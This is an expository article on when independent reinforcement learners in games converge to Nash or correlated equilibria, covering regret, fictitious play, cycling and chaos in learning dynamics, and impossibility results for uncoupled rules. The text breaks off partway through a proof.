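# When independent learning agents converge to equilibrium

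## What independent learners are and what equilibrium means

An independent learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour using only its own observations and payoffs, without a shared trainer or any exchange of plans with other agents. An example is two shops whose software resets prices every hour, if each program uses only its own shop's sales and the prices on the other shop's website. The best price for one shop depends on what the other charges, which also keeps changing. Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since at least 1951, when George Brown proposed a model of learning in games that is still standard. Computer scientists took it up in the 1990s, when they began running several reinforcement learners (programs that learn by trial and error from rewards) in one environment. The main question is whether the agents' behaviour eventually settles, and where. The usual candidate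 is a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can given what the others do.

### Games and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has a set of players (also called agents), a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff table, and any numbers ranked in the same order would serve equally well.

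| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action or strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Defecting is the best response to cooperation (5 rather than 3) and also to defection (1 rather than 0), so two players who each choose a best response will both defect and get 1. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only its own action. Both would get 3 if they cooperated, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome for the agents that reach it.

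Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. Each player shows a coin; the row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium, because the loser could always win by turning its coin over. The players need mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to actions. If the row player shows heads with probability $\alpha$ and the column player with probability $\beta$, the row player expects to earn $(2\alpha-1)(2\beta-1)$ and the column player expects the negative of that. When $\beta = 1/2$, the row player expects to earn zero whatever it does, and the same holds for the column player when $\alpha = 1/2$. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability $1/2$.

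For the general definition, write $\pi^i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $\pi^{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $U^i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, define a set of strategies $\pi_*$ as an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative $\pi^i$,

$$U^i(\pi_*^i, \pi_*^{-i}) \;\ge\; U^i(\pi^i, \pi_*^{-i}) - \varepsilon .$$

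Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives an exact Nash equilibrium. A positive $\varepsilon$ gives an approximate one, in which a player could gain by switching strategies, but by at most $\varepsilon$. If the row player in matching pennies shows heads 55% of the time and the column player 50%, the column player could gain 0.1 on average by always showing tails, so this pair of strategies is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium.

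John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, but this does not guarantee that anyone will play it. Ozdaglar and colleagues give the example of a classroom game in which each student picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. Yet students who play once pick numbers that average around 30, and anyone who reasoned all the way down to 0 loses. If the class plays repeatedly and sees the results, the picks drift towards 0, so the students learn to play what they did not work out in advance.

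### Markov games

In the games above nothing changes between rounds except the players. Often the situation changes as well: stock runs down, or a robot moves across a room. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, adds a set of states to cover this. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write it as

$$\langle N, S, \{A^i\}, T, \{r^i\}, \gamma \rangle ,$$

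where $N$ is the number of agents, $S$ the set of states and $A^i$ the actions open to agent $i$. At step $t$ the agents see the state $s_t$ and choose actions simultaneously, which together make up the joint action $a_t$. Agent $i$ receives the reward $r^i(s_t, a_t)$, and the next state follows with probabilities $T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case a mixed strategy for each state, and agent $i$ tries to maximise its expected discounted return

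$$J^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^i(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

With one agent, this is the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning, and with one state it is the same game repeated. The definition of Nash equilibrium is the same, with $J$ in place of $U$. The equilibrium is called Markov perfect if the policies depend only on the current state and the condition holds from every state. Finite discounted games always have a Markov perfect equilibrium, but D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that we should not generally expect standard decentralised algorithms to reach it.

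### Learning alone and learning among learners

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a standard rule for a single agent. The agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. When it moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \lambda\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right].$$

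The term in brackets is the gap between the latest evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate $\lambda$ sets how much of that gap the agent closes. An environment is stationary if its rewards and transition probabilities stay fixed. When an agent is alone in a stationary environment, its estimates converge to the true values without a model of the environment, provided it tries every action in every state infinitely often and shrinks $\lambda$ at a suitable pace.

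Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished two ways of applying this rule to several agents. An independent learner records only its own action and reward. A joint action learner records everyone's actions, learns a value for each combination, and counts the others' past actions to predict their next ones. In a game where two agents each choose between two actions, and both get 10 if they match and nothing if they don't, an independent learner learns two values, one for each of its actions, while a joint action learner learns four, one for each combination.

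Across 100 simulated trials of this game, the independent learners coordinated quickly and reached each of the two matching outcomes about half the time. The joint action learners did only somewhat better, which is surprising given their extra information. To choose its own action, a joint action learner averages its four values over its forecast of the other agent's action. This gives it roughly the two numbers an independent learner would have learned directly.

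Other authors use "independent" more broadly. Ozdaglar and colleagues count an agent as independent even if it watches its opponent's moves, as long as the two do not coordinate their learning. They also consider agents that may not know an opponent exists.

Under either usage, the single-agent guarantee lapses once the other agents learn too. Let $\pi_k^{-i}$ be the other agents' policies after $k$ updates. Lin and colleagues state the difficulty in one line:

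$$J^i(\pi^i, \pi_k^{-i}) \neq J^i(\pi^i, \pi_{k+1}^{-i}).$$

When other agents change their policies, agent $i$'s policy can earn a different amount even if that policy and the rules of the game stay the same. In matching pennies, showing heads earns the row player $2\beta - 1$ on average, where $\beta$ is the probability that the column player shows heads. If the column player moves from showing heads 80% of the time to 30%, this average falls from 0.6 to −0.4. A Q-learner whose estimate mixes rewards from the two periods will have the wrong value for both.

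This is what researchers mean when they call the environment non-stationary. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) trace the problem to the best response, which depends on the other agents' policies and so changes whenever they do. Claus and Boutilier observe that even without a guarantee, applying Q-learning naively can still work if every agent's strategy eventually settles, because the environment is then stationary again. But this is circular because each agent needs the others to settle first.

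### Three rules designed with opponents in mind

Fictitious play, Brown's model from 1951, has each agent assume that its opponent draws every move from one fixed mixed strategy. The agent estimates that strategy from the opponent's past moves and plays a best response to the estimate. With $\hat\pi_k^{-i}$ for agent $i$'s belief at round $k$ and $a_k^{-i}$ for the move it then observes,

$$\hat\pi_{k+1}^{-i} = \hat\pi_k^{-i} + \frac{1}{k+1}\left(a_k^{-i} - \hat\pi_k^{-i}\right), \qquad a_k^i \in \arg\max_{a^i}\, \mathbb{E}_{a^{-i}\sim\hat\pi_k^{-i}}\left[r^i(a^i, a^{-i})\right].$$

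An agent using fictitious play assumes that its opponent has a fixed strategy, estimates that strategy from the opponent's past moves, and plays a best response. In matching pennies, if the opponent has shown heads in six of ten rounds, the row player, who wins when the coins match, estimates the chance of heads at 0.6 and shows heads. The assumption of a fixed strategy is false whenever the opponent is also learning. To use fictitious play, an agent must see the opponent's moves and know its own payoffs, but it doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs.

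Gradient ascent replaces the jump to a best response with a small step in the direction that raises expected payoff. For games with two players and two actions, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, write the row player's update as $\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \eta\,\partial V_r/\partial\alpha$, where $V_r$ is its expected payoff and $\eta$ the step size. The column player does the same with its own payoff. Matching pennies then gives

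$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \eta(4\beta_k - 2), \qquad \beta_{k+1} = \beta_k + \eta(2 - 4\alpha_k),$$

with both probabilities held between 0 and 1. The row player leans towards heads when the column player favours heads, while the column player leans away from whatever the row player favours, and so the pair can circle the equilibrium without stopping there. In this form each player must see the other's probabilities, not just the coin. A noisier version of the rule works from observed moves.

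Multiplicative weights starts with equal probabilities on all actions and shifts them towards those that have paid best so far. If $r_\tau(a)$ is what action $a$ would have paid in round $\tau$, the agent plays $a$ in round $t$ with probability

$$p_t(a) \propto \exp\left(\eta \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} r_\tau(a)\right).$$

The agent therefore has to find out after each round what reward every action would have given, including those it did not take. Q-learning needs only the reward for the action the agent took.

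### Regret and the weaker equilibria

Multiplicative weights comes with a guarantee that survives non-stationarity, but it concerns regret, not equilibrium. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single fixed action than with what it played:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i^T = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(a, x_{-i}^t) - u_i(x_i^t, x_{-i}^t)\right],$$

where $x_i^t$ is agent $i$'s mixed strategy in round $t$, $x_{-i}^t$ the others' strategies, and $u_i$ its expected payoff. A no-regret rule is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that average regret per round falls to zero. For $n$ actions with payoffs between 0 and $B$, and a suitable $\eta$, multiplicative weights keeps total regret below $2B\sqrt{T\log n}$, a bound that *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* (2024) restates. With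 two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, that comes to about 0.17 per round after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000. The bound holds however the other agents behave.

The regret calculation holds the other agents' moves fixed, though, so it ignores how they would have reacted if the agent had played differently. Suppose an agent cooperates in every round of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's last move. The agent earns 3 a round. Its regret is 2 a round, because defecting against the same sequence of cooperative moves would have earned 5. But if it had actually defected in every round, it would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that.

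When every agent has low regret, their joint play approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium in which the agents' actions can depend on each other. Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, illustrates this with two drivers who meet at a traffic light. A driver who goes while the other stops earns 1, a driver who stops earns 0, and if both go, each loses 5. The light shows green to one driver, chosen by a fair coin toss, and red to the other. If the other driver obeys the light, a driver who sees green does better by going (1 rather than 0), and one who sees red does better by stopping (0 rather than −5). The light's distribution over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium because neither driver gains by departing from the signal after seeing it.

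A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less. No agent may gain by switching to one fixed action throughout, before it sees any recommendation. In symbols, a distribution $\mu$ over joint actions qualifies if, for every agent $i$ and every fixed action $a_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[u_i(a)\right].$$

Obeying the light earns 0.5 on average, always stopping earns 0, and always going earns −2, so the light passes this test too. (Barakat's notes give 0.5 for always going, an arithmetic error that doesn't change the conclusion.) Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but neither statement is true in reverse.

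Suppose we pick one of the $T$ rounds of learning at random and draw the actions from that round's strategies. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) states that the resulting distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error equal to the largest regret divided by $T$. Two drivers can produce the same record of play as a traffic light without having one, by taking turns, with one going on odd rounds and the other on even rounds.

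Barakat points out that a coarse correlated equilibrium can put all its probability on strictly dominated strategies, meaning ones that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. No Nash equilibrium allows that, so a proof that agents have low regret is much weaker than a proof that they play a Nash equilibrium.

This raises three questions. When do independent learners settle at a Nash equilibrium, and when can no learning rule guarantee that they will? An agent may also teach, accepting a lower payoff now to change what another agent learns to do later. Does teaching make the group settle sooner, or keep it moving for longer? Finally, is a long transition, the period before behaviour settles, a problem for the people who have to oversee the agents during it?

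## Different meanings of convergence

Researchers use "convergence" to mean four different things, and a pair of learning agents can converge in one sense but not in the others.

If agent $i$ uses strategy $x_i^t$ in round $t$, its average strategy after $T$ rounds is $\bar x_i^T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_i^t$. Time-average convergence means that the agents' average strategies approach an equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence concerns their current strategies. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the strategies in every round $T$ forming an $f(T)$-approximate Nash equilibrium, where $f(T)$ falls to zero. If the current strategies settle at one point, their averages converge to the same point, but the averages can converge even when the current strategies don't settle.

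Convergence of beliefs concerns what the agents expect of each other. In fictitious play, an agent's belief is roughly the frequency of its opponent's past moves, so the belief can approach an equilibrium strategy while the agent's own moves do not. This can happen in the coordination game where both agents get 10 if they match and nothing otherwise. Suppose agent 1 initially leans slightly towards expecting B from agent 2, and agent 2 leans equally slightly towards expecting A from agent 1. Agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays A, so they don't match. Each has now seen the action it did not expect, which is enough to change its prediction, so both switch and fail to match again, and this repeats forever. Their beliefs approach 50–50, the game's mixed equilibrium, which would give each of them 5 on average, but they earn nothing in any round.

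Finally, play can converge to a set of equilibria, meaning that its distance from the nearest equilibrium in the set shrinks to zero. The nearest equilibrium may change from round to round. For example, an agent with two actions that have identical consequences for everyone can drift between them indefinitely without leaving the set.

### What vanishing regret proves

The proof that low regret brings average joint play to the set of coarse correlated equilibria is short. As before, draw actions from a randomly chosen one of the first $T$ rounds, and call their distribution $\mu_T$. For any agent $i$ and any fixed action $a_i'$,

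$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu_T}\left[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\right] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(a_i', x_{-i}^t) - u_i(x^t)\right] \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_i^T}{T}.$$

The equality follows from writing out the average, and the inequality holds because regret is measured against the best fixed action. If every agent's average regret vanishes, then in the limit nobody gains by switching to a fixed action, which is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. With finitely many joint actions, every subsequence of the $\mu_T$ has a limit point, and every limit point is such an equilibrium. The distance from $\mu_T$ to the set of these equilibria therefore goes to zero, although $\mu_T$ itself may not converge.

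A stronger condition is that every agent's swap regret vanishes. Swap regret measures what an agent would have gained by replacing one action with another in every round where it used the first. Under this condition, average play approaches a smaller set, the correlated equilibria. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) recalls this result and explains why neither argument carries over directly to Markov games. A different policy would have taken the agent to different states, and how often it reached each of them would have depended on the other agents' changing policies, which the agent doesn't know.

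In two-player zero-sum games the same reasoning gives a Nash equilibrium. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the two players' strategies in round $t$, $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ their averages, $u$ the row player's payoff, $\bar u$ its average over the $T$ rounds, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the average regrets. Because expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities,

$$\max_a u(a,\bar q) - \bar u = r_1, \qquad \bar u - \min_b u(\bar p, b) = r_2 .$$

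Adding the two removes $\bar u$ and leaves

$$\max_a u(a,\bar q) - \min_b u(\bar p,b) = r_1 + r_2 .$$

The payoff $u(\bar p,\bar q)$ lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player can gain more than $r_1+r_2$ by deviating from its average strategy. Cai and colleagues prove the same identity for networks of agents who play two-player games with their neighbours, provided all payoffs in the network sum to zero.

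The cancellation occurs only when one player's gain is the other's loss. The two drivers who take turns at the crossing have no regret, and each goes half the time. If each instead went with probability 1/2 independently, they would crash a quarter of the time and earn −1 each on average, and either could gain 1 by always stopping. The drivers' joint record is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but their separate averages are far from a Nash equilibrium.

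### Matching pennies, step by step

Even in zero-sum games the result covers only averages. In matching pennies, let $x$ and $y$ be the distances of the row and column players' probabilities of heads from one half. In these terms, the simultaneous gradient updates with step size $s$ become

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 4s\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 4s\,x_t .$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+16s^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2),$$

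so each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+16s^2}$. With $s = 0.05$ this is 1.0198, or about 2% a step. The pair also turns by about 11 degrees each time, so it completes a loop every 32 steps or so.

Suppose the row player starts at 55% heads and the column player at 50%. After 118 steps the row player shows heads 37% of the time and the column player 99%, and the row player could gain 1.24 a round by always showing heads. Over those same 118 rounds, however, their average probabilities of heads are 48% and 49%, and a player facing these averages could gain only about 0.04. The averages stay close to one half because the first update rule makes each $y_t$ proportional to a change in $x$. Adding up the changes gives

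$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t = \frac{x_{T+1}-x_1}{4sT},$$

and $x$ can never be larger than one half, so the average shrinks roughly as $1/T$ while the spiral grows. On the next step the column player's probability would exceed 1, and the rule holds it there.

Shrinking the step size over time makes the averages converge, but not play itself. With a fixed step, the standard bound on average regret levels off at an amount proportional to $s$, and *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) points out that the no-regret guarantee for rules of this family requires a shrinking step. With the usual choice, $s_t = c/\sqrt{t}$, average regret goes to zero, so the averages converge. But each step still multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+16c^2/t$, and because $\sum 1/t$ diverges, the product of these factors grows without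 limit. Play still spirals outward to the edge, though more slowly, and it can't settle at the equilibrium because every step taken nearby leads away from it.

A small change to the rule turns the spiral inward. An optimistic agent assumes that its gradient will change in the next round by as much as it changed in the last one. If $g_t$ is the current gradient, it steps along $g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1}) = 2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which in matching pennies gives

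$$x_{t+1} = x_t + s(8y_t - 4y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - s(8x_t - 4x_{t-1}).$$

Writing $z = x + iy$ combines these into $z_{t+1} = (1-8si)z_t + 4si\,z_{t-1}$. The solutions are combinations of powers of the two roots of $\lambda^2 = (1-8si)\lambda + 4si$, and for steps up to 1/8 the larger root has size

$$|\lambda| = \sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1-64s^2}}{2}} < 1 .$$

At $s = 0.05$ this is 0.979, so the distance now shrinks by about 2% a step. From the same starting point, it falls from 0.05 to about 0.004 in 118 steps.

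An ordinary gradient step moves the agents away from the equilibrium because it points along the tangent of a circle around it, and a straight move along a tangent ends outside the circle. The optimistic step uses something close to the gradient at the end of the move, which tilts inward. The extra-gradient method has a similar effect. Both agents take a trial step, measure their gradients at the new point, and apply them from the old one. Optimistic multiplicative weights makes the same adjustment as optimistic gradient by counting the most recent payoffs twice.

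### Cycles

As the step size goes to zero, the outward drift disappears and play circles the equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues generalised this result to "follow the regularised leader", a family of rules in which an agent maximises its total past payoff minus a penalty that keeps it from jumping to extremes. Different penalties give multiplicative weights and gradient ascent. In continuous time, such an agent's average regret is at most a constant divided by $t$, whatever the others do, which is better than any rule can guarantee against arbitrary opponents in discrete rounds. Yet in a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

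Their proof has two parts. First, the dynamics preserve volume in the space of cumulative payoff differences, so a set of starting points can't collapse to a single point. Second, a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant along each path, as the radius does in matching pennies, so the path can't run off to infinity. The result then follows from Poincaré's recurrence theorem of 1890, even if the two agents use different penalties. If no equilibrium uses every action, the agents gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest, so play reaches a single point only if the game has a unique equilibrium in pure strategies. Agents that settle and agents that cycle can have equally low regret, so measuring regret isn't enough to tell them apart.

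In these games the averages at least converge. Lloyd Shapley had shown in 1964 that outside zero-sum games even this can fail. In his example each player has three actions:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player earns 1 by choosing the same action as the column player. The column player earns 1 by answering action 1 with action 3, action 3 with action 2, and action 2 with action 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

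Suppose both players use fictitious play and start at (1, 1). The column player sees the row player choosing 1 and eventually switches to 3. The row player keeps choosing 1 until its record of the column player's moves contains more 3s than 1s, then also switches to 3. The column player then switches to 2, and play keeps cycling through (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) and back to (1, 1). The runs at each pair get longer because a player switches only when the opponent's recent moves outweigh the earlier history. Over time, each run comes to last about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so a complete cycle takes roughly ten times as long as the previous cycle. The latest run is always a sizeable share of the record, so the frequencies never settle. Those frequencies are also the players' beliefs, so neither the time averages nor the beliefs converge.

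Shapley's argument covers a class of payoffs and doesn't depend on how the players break ties or whether they move in turn. Both players do better in the cycle than at the equilibrium, where each averages 1/3. One of the two earns 1 in every round of the cycle, so in the long run each averages between about 0.41 and 0.59.

People's average play seems to stay close to equilibrium even when theory predicts that the equilibrium is unstable under learning. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs of subjects repeatedly played three-action games. Theory predicted a stable equilibrium in one game and an unstable one in the other. Average play was close to equilibrium in both, despite strong cycles in the data.

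### Chaos

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that learning in rock–paper–scissors can be chaotic, which makes it harder to predict than a cycle. Their players followed a continuous-time version of reinforcement learning, in which an action becomes more frequent when its payoff is higher than the player's current average. A tie gave one player a payoff of $\epsilon$ and the other $-\epsilon$, so the game remained zero-sum. They tested for chaos using the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two almost identical starting points move apart. Of the five starting points for which they list exponents, none gave chaos at $\epsilon = 0$, three did at 0.25 and four at 0.5. At the largest exponent, about 0.062, a small gap doubles about every 11 units of time. The five points lie along one line in the strategy space, so these counts are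 a poor guide to how common chaos is overall.

The players' average payoff was the same as at the equilibrium, though their payoffs fluctuated more from moment to moment. This result depends on the game being zero-sum and on the players having low regret. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaos among agents whose interests largely agree and who learn with fixed step sizes. These agents fail to coordinate their use of shared resources, and even their time-average performance is worse than at equilibrium.

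Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied learning in typical large games by generating two-player games with 50 actions per player and random payoffs. They simulated players who choose action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i}$, where the score $Q_i$ adds up the action's past payoffs but loses a fraction $\alpha$ of its value at each step. They averaged over at least ten random games for each combination of settings. Play usually settled when the game was nearly zero-sum and players had short memories (large $\alpha$). It usually cycled or became chaotic when memories were long and the two players' payoffs were unrelated. The most complicated motion appeared with long memories and moderately opposed payoffs (a correlation of about −0.6).

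When play settles in this model, the action probabilities are proportional to $e^{(\beta/\alpha)\,\text{payoff}}$, so inferior actions keep some probability and the fixed point is generally not an exact Nash equilibrium. Some games followed a complicated path for a long time before suddenly settling at a fixed point.

There is some evidence that these settings are realistic. Estimates from laboratory experiments put $\alpha/\beta$ at around 0.03, which can fall in the chaotic region when the game isn't zero-sum, but the experiments used games with only a few actions. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) found that the range of settings in which learning reaches a stable fixed point shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2019)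 found that loops of best responses, like the one in Shapley's game, predict when six well-known learning rules fail to converge, and that such loops dominate in complicated, competitive games. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves a general limit on game dynamics, of which such failures are instances.

### Rules that make current play settle

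In zero-sum games, optimistic gradient and extra-gradient achieve last-iterate convergence, whereas several variants of multiplicative weights do not (*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, 2026). Optimistic multiplicative weights converges if the equilibrium is unique, but it can be arbitrarily slow in some games.

Cai and colleagues found a more direct method, which is to play the average. Each agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background, and in round $t$ it plays the mean of all the strategies the algorithm has produced so far. The algorithm needs to know how each action would have done against the opponent's latest background strategy $q_t$, but the opponent is playing its own running average $\bar q_t$. Linearity solves this, since

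$$u(a,q_t) = t\,u(a,\bar q_t) - (t-1)\,u(a,\bar q_{t-1}).$$

Each agent can therefore reconstruct the feedback it needs from two successive rounds, without communicating. The background algorithms then run exactly as they would have if the agents had played the algorithms' outputs, and a guarantee about average play becomes a guarantee about current play. This works only if every agent follows the procedure, because the reconstruction relies on the opponent playing its running average.

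An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it took must estimate the payoffs of its other actions. In one approach, agents stay close to their running average strategy for a phase of rounds, estimate payoffs during that phase, and only then update. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends this approach to more general sets of strategies.

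Outside zero-sum games, the results are weaker. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games*, analyse optimistic gradient ascent in general Markov games and obtain either an approximate Nash equilibrium or a bound on how much worse the group does than its best possible outcome. The bound gives little information about whether any agent's behaviour has settled.

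### What someone watching the agents needs

Averages are enough for someone who cares only about total payoffs, but someone watching current behaviour needs last-iterate convergence in every round. Agents can easily meet a guarantee for one round fixed in advance without settling. As Cai and colleagues note, they could run any no-regret rule for $T-1$ rounds and then switch to their average in round $T$. *The Harder Path* (2026) distinguishes last-iterate convergence from "output convergence", in which an algorithm can report a near-equilibrium strategy but nothing constrains what the agents play.

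The observer also usually sees the players' moves but not their strategies. At the equilibrium of matching pennies the coins still vary from round to round, so variation alone doesn't show that the players have failed to converge. In the spiral with $s = 0.05$, averaging the moves over the last 32 rounds would cover a full loop and hide most of the motion. Averaging over the last eight would reveal it, but eight coin tosses give a noisy estimate. Waiting for behaviour to stop changing is also unreliable, because in Shapley's game the players can repeat the same pair of actions for a thousand rounds, then switch to another pair and repeat that for even longer.

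Access to the agents' internal parameters helps an observer tell whether they settle or cycle. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) trained pairs of independent Q-learners that use neural networks instead of tables, and tracked their parameters over time. One measure estimates the dimension of the path that the parameters trace in the long run, which is about 0 for a fixed point and 1 for a loop. Over eight runs it came to 1.15 in matching pennies and 0.44 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the parameters varied about 20 times as much in matching pennies. They conclude that the agents cycle in matching pennies and settle in the prisoner's dilemma. The evidence doesn't fully fit this conclusion, since 0.44 is some way from zero and the Lyapunov exponent in matching pennies was slightly positive (0.039),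 which suggests chaos by their own criterion. They also plot every pair of times at which the parameters were nearly the same. Evenly spaced diagonal stripes indicate a cycle, and an observer can look for them without knowing where the equilibrium is.

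## Why learning without knowledge of others' payoffs has no general guarantee

Optimistic gradient settles in matching pennies, where ordinary gradient ascent spirals away, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that when players don't know each other's payoffs, no rule in a broad class converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. This holds even among games with only one equilibrium. Players who know everyone's payoffs can compute an equilibrium $\bar x$ and move their current strategies $x$ straight towards it by following $\dot x = \bar x - x$, where the dot means the rate of change over time. But players often lack this knowledge. A shop, for example, rarely knows its competitor's costs.

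### Uncoupled and radically uncoupled rules

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. They may depend on the player's own payoff function $u^i$ and on everyone's current strategies $x$:

$$\dot x^i = F^i(x;\, u^i).$$

An uncoupled player adjusts in the same way in any two games where their own payoffs and the strategies they face are the same, even if the other players' payoffs differ. Fictitious play and gradient ascent are uncoupled, but so are many foolish rules, because the definition doesn't require a player to move towards higher payoffs. In earlier examples of failure to converge, such as Shapley's cycle, players respond more or less sensibly to what they see. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that not knowing the other players' payoffs is enough to rule out a general guarantee of convergence to equilibrium.

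Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, call a rule radically uncoupled if it depends on neither the opponent's payoffs nor the opponent's actions. The player sees only its own payoffs and may not know that an opponent exists. An independent Q-learner fits this description. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, uses "completely uncoupled" in much the same sense, where a player knows only its own action set and past actions and payoffs.

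### Three players who each want to differ from the next

Hart and Mas-Colell's proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each of three players chooses A or B. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player $i$'s payoffs are

| | Next player chooses A | Next player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player $i$ chooses A** | 0 | $a^i$ |
| **Player $i$ chooses B** | 1 | 0 |

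where $a^i$ is a number close to 1. In Jordan's game all three are exactly 1. No equilibrium in fixed actions exists, because three players in a circle can't all differ from the next one when there are only two actions.

Let $x^i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses A. A player will mix only if both actions pay the same, which for player 3 means $a^3(1-x^1) = x^1$, or

$$x^1 = \frac{a^3}{1+a^3}.$$

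So player 3's payoffs determine player 1's equilibrium strategy. Likewise, player 1's payoffs determine player 2's strategy, and player 2's payoffs determine player 3's. In the equilibrium of Jordan's game, each player chooses A with probability 1/2.

Suppose that an uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all games of this kind. Let $f^1(x^1,x^2,x^3)$ be the speed at which player 1's probability changes in Jordan's game. If $a^3$ rises from 1 to about 1.083 and the other payoffs stay the same, the equilibrium moves to (0.52, 0.5, 0.5). The rule must come to rest there, so player 1's speed at that point is zero in the changed game. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and under an uncoupled rule its speed doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. Its speed at (0.52, 0.5, 0.5) must therefore also be zero in Jordan's game, where its equilibrium probability is 0.5.

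Other values of $a^3$ give the same result for every $x^1$ near 1/2. So when players 2 and 3 are at 1/2, player 1 doesn't correct a small deviation from 1/2 in either direction. The derivative of $f^1$ with respect to $x^1$ is therefore zero at the equilibrium. By the same argument, players 2 and 3 don't correct their own deviations.

To see why this makes the equilibrium unstable, let $d^i$ be player $i$'s distance from 1/2. When these distances are small, each player's speed is approximately a weighted sum of all three:

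$$\dot d^1 = J_{11}d^1 + J_{12}d^2 + J_{13}d^3,$$

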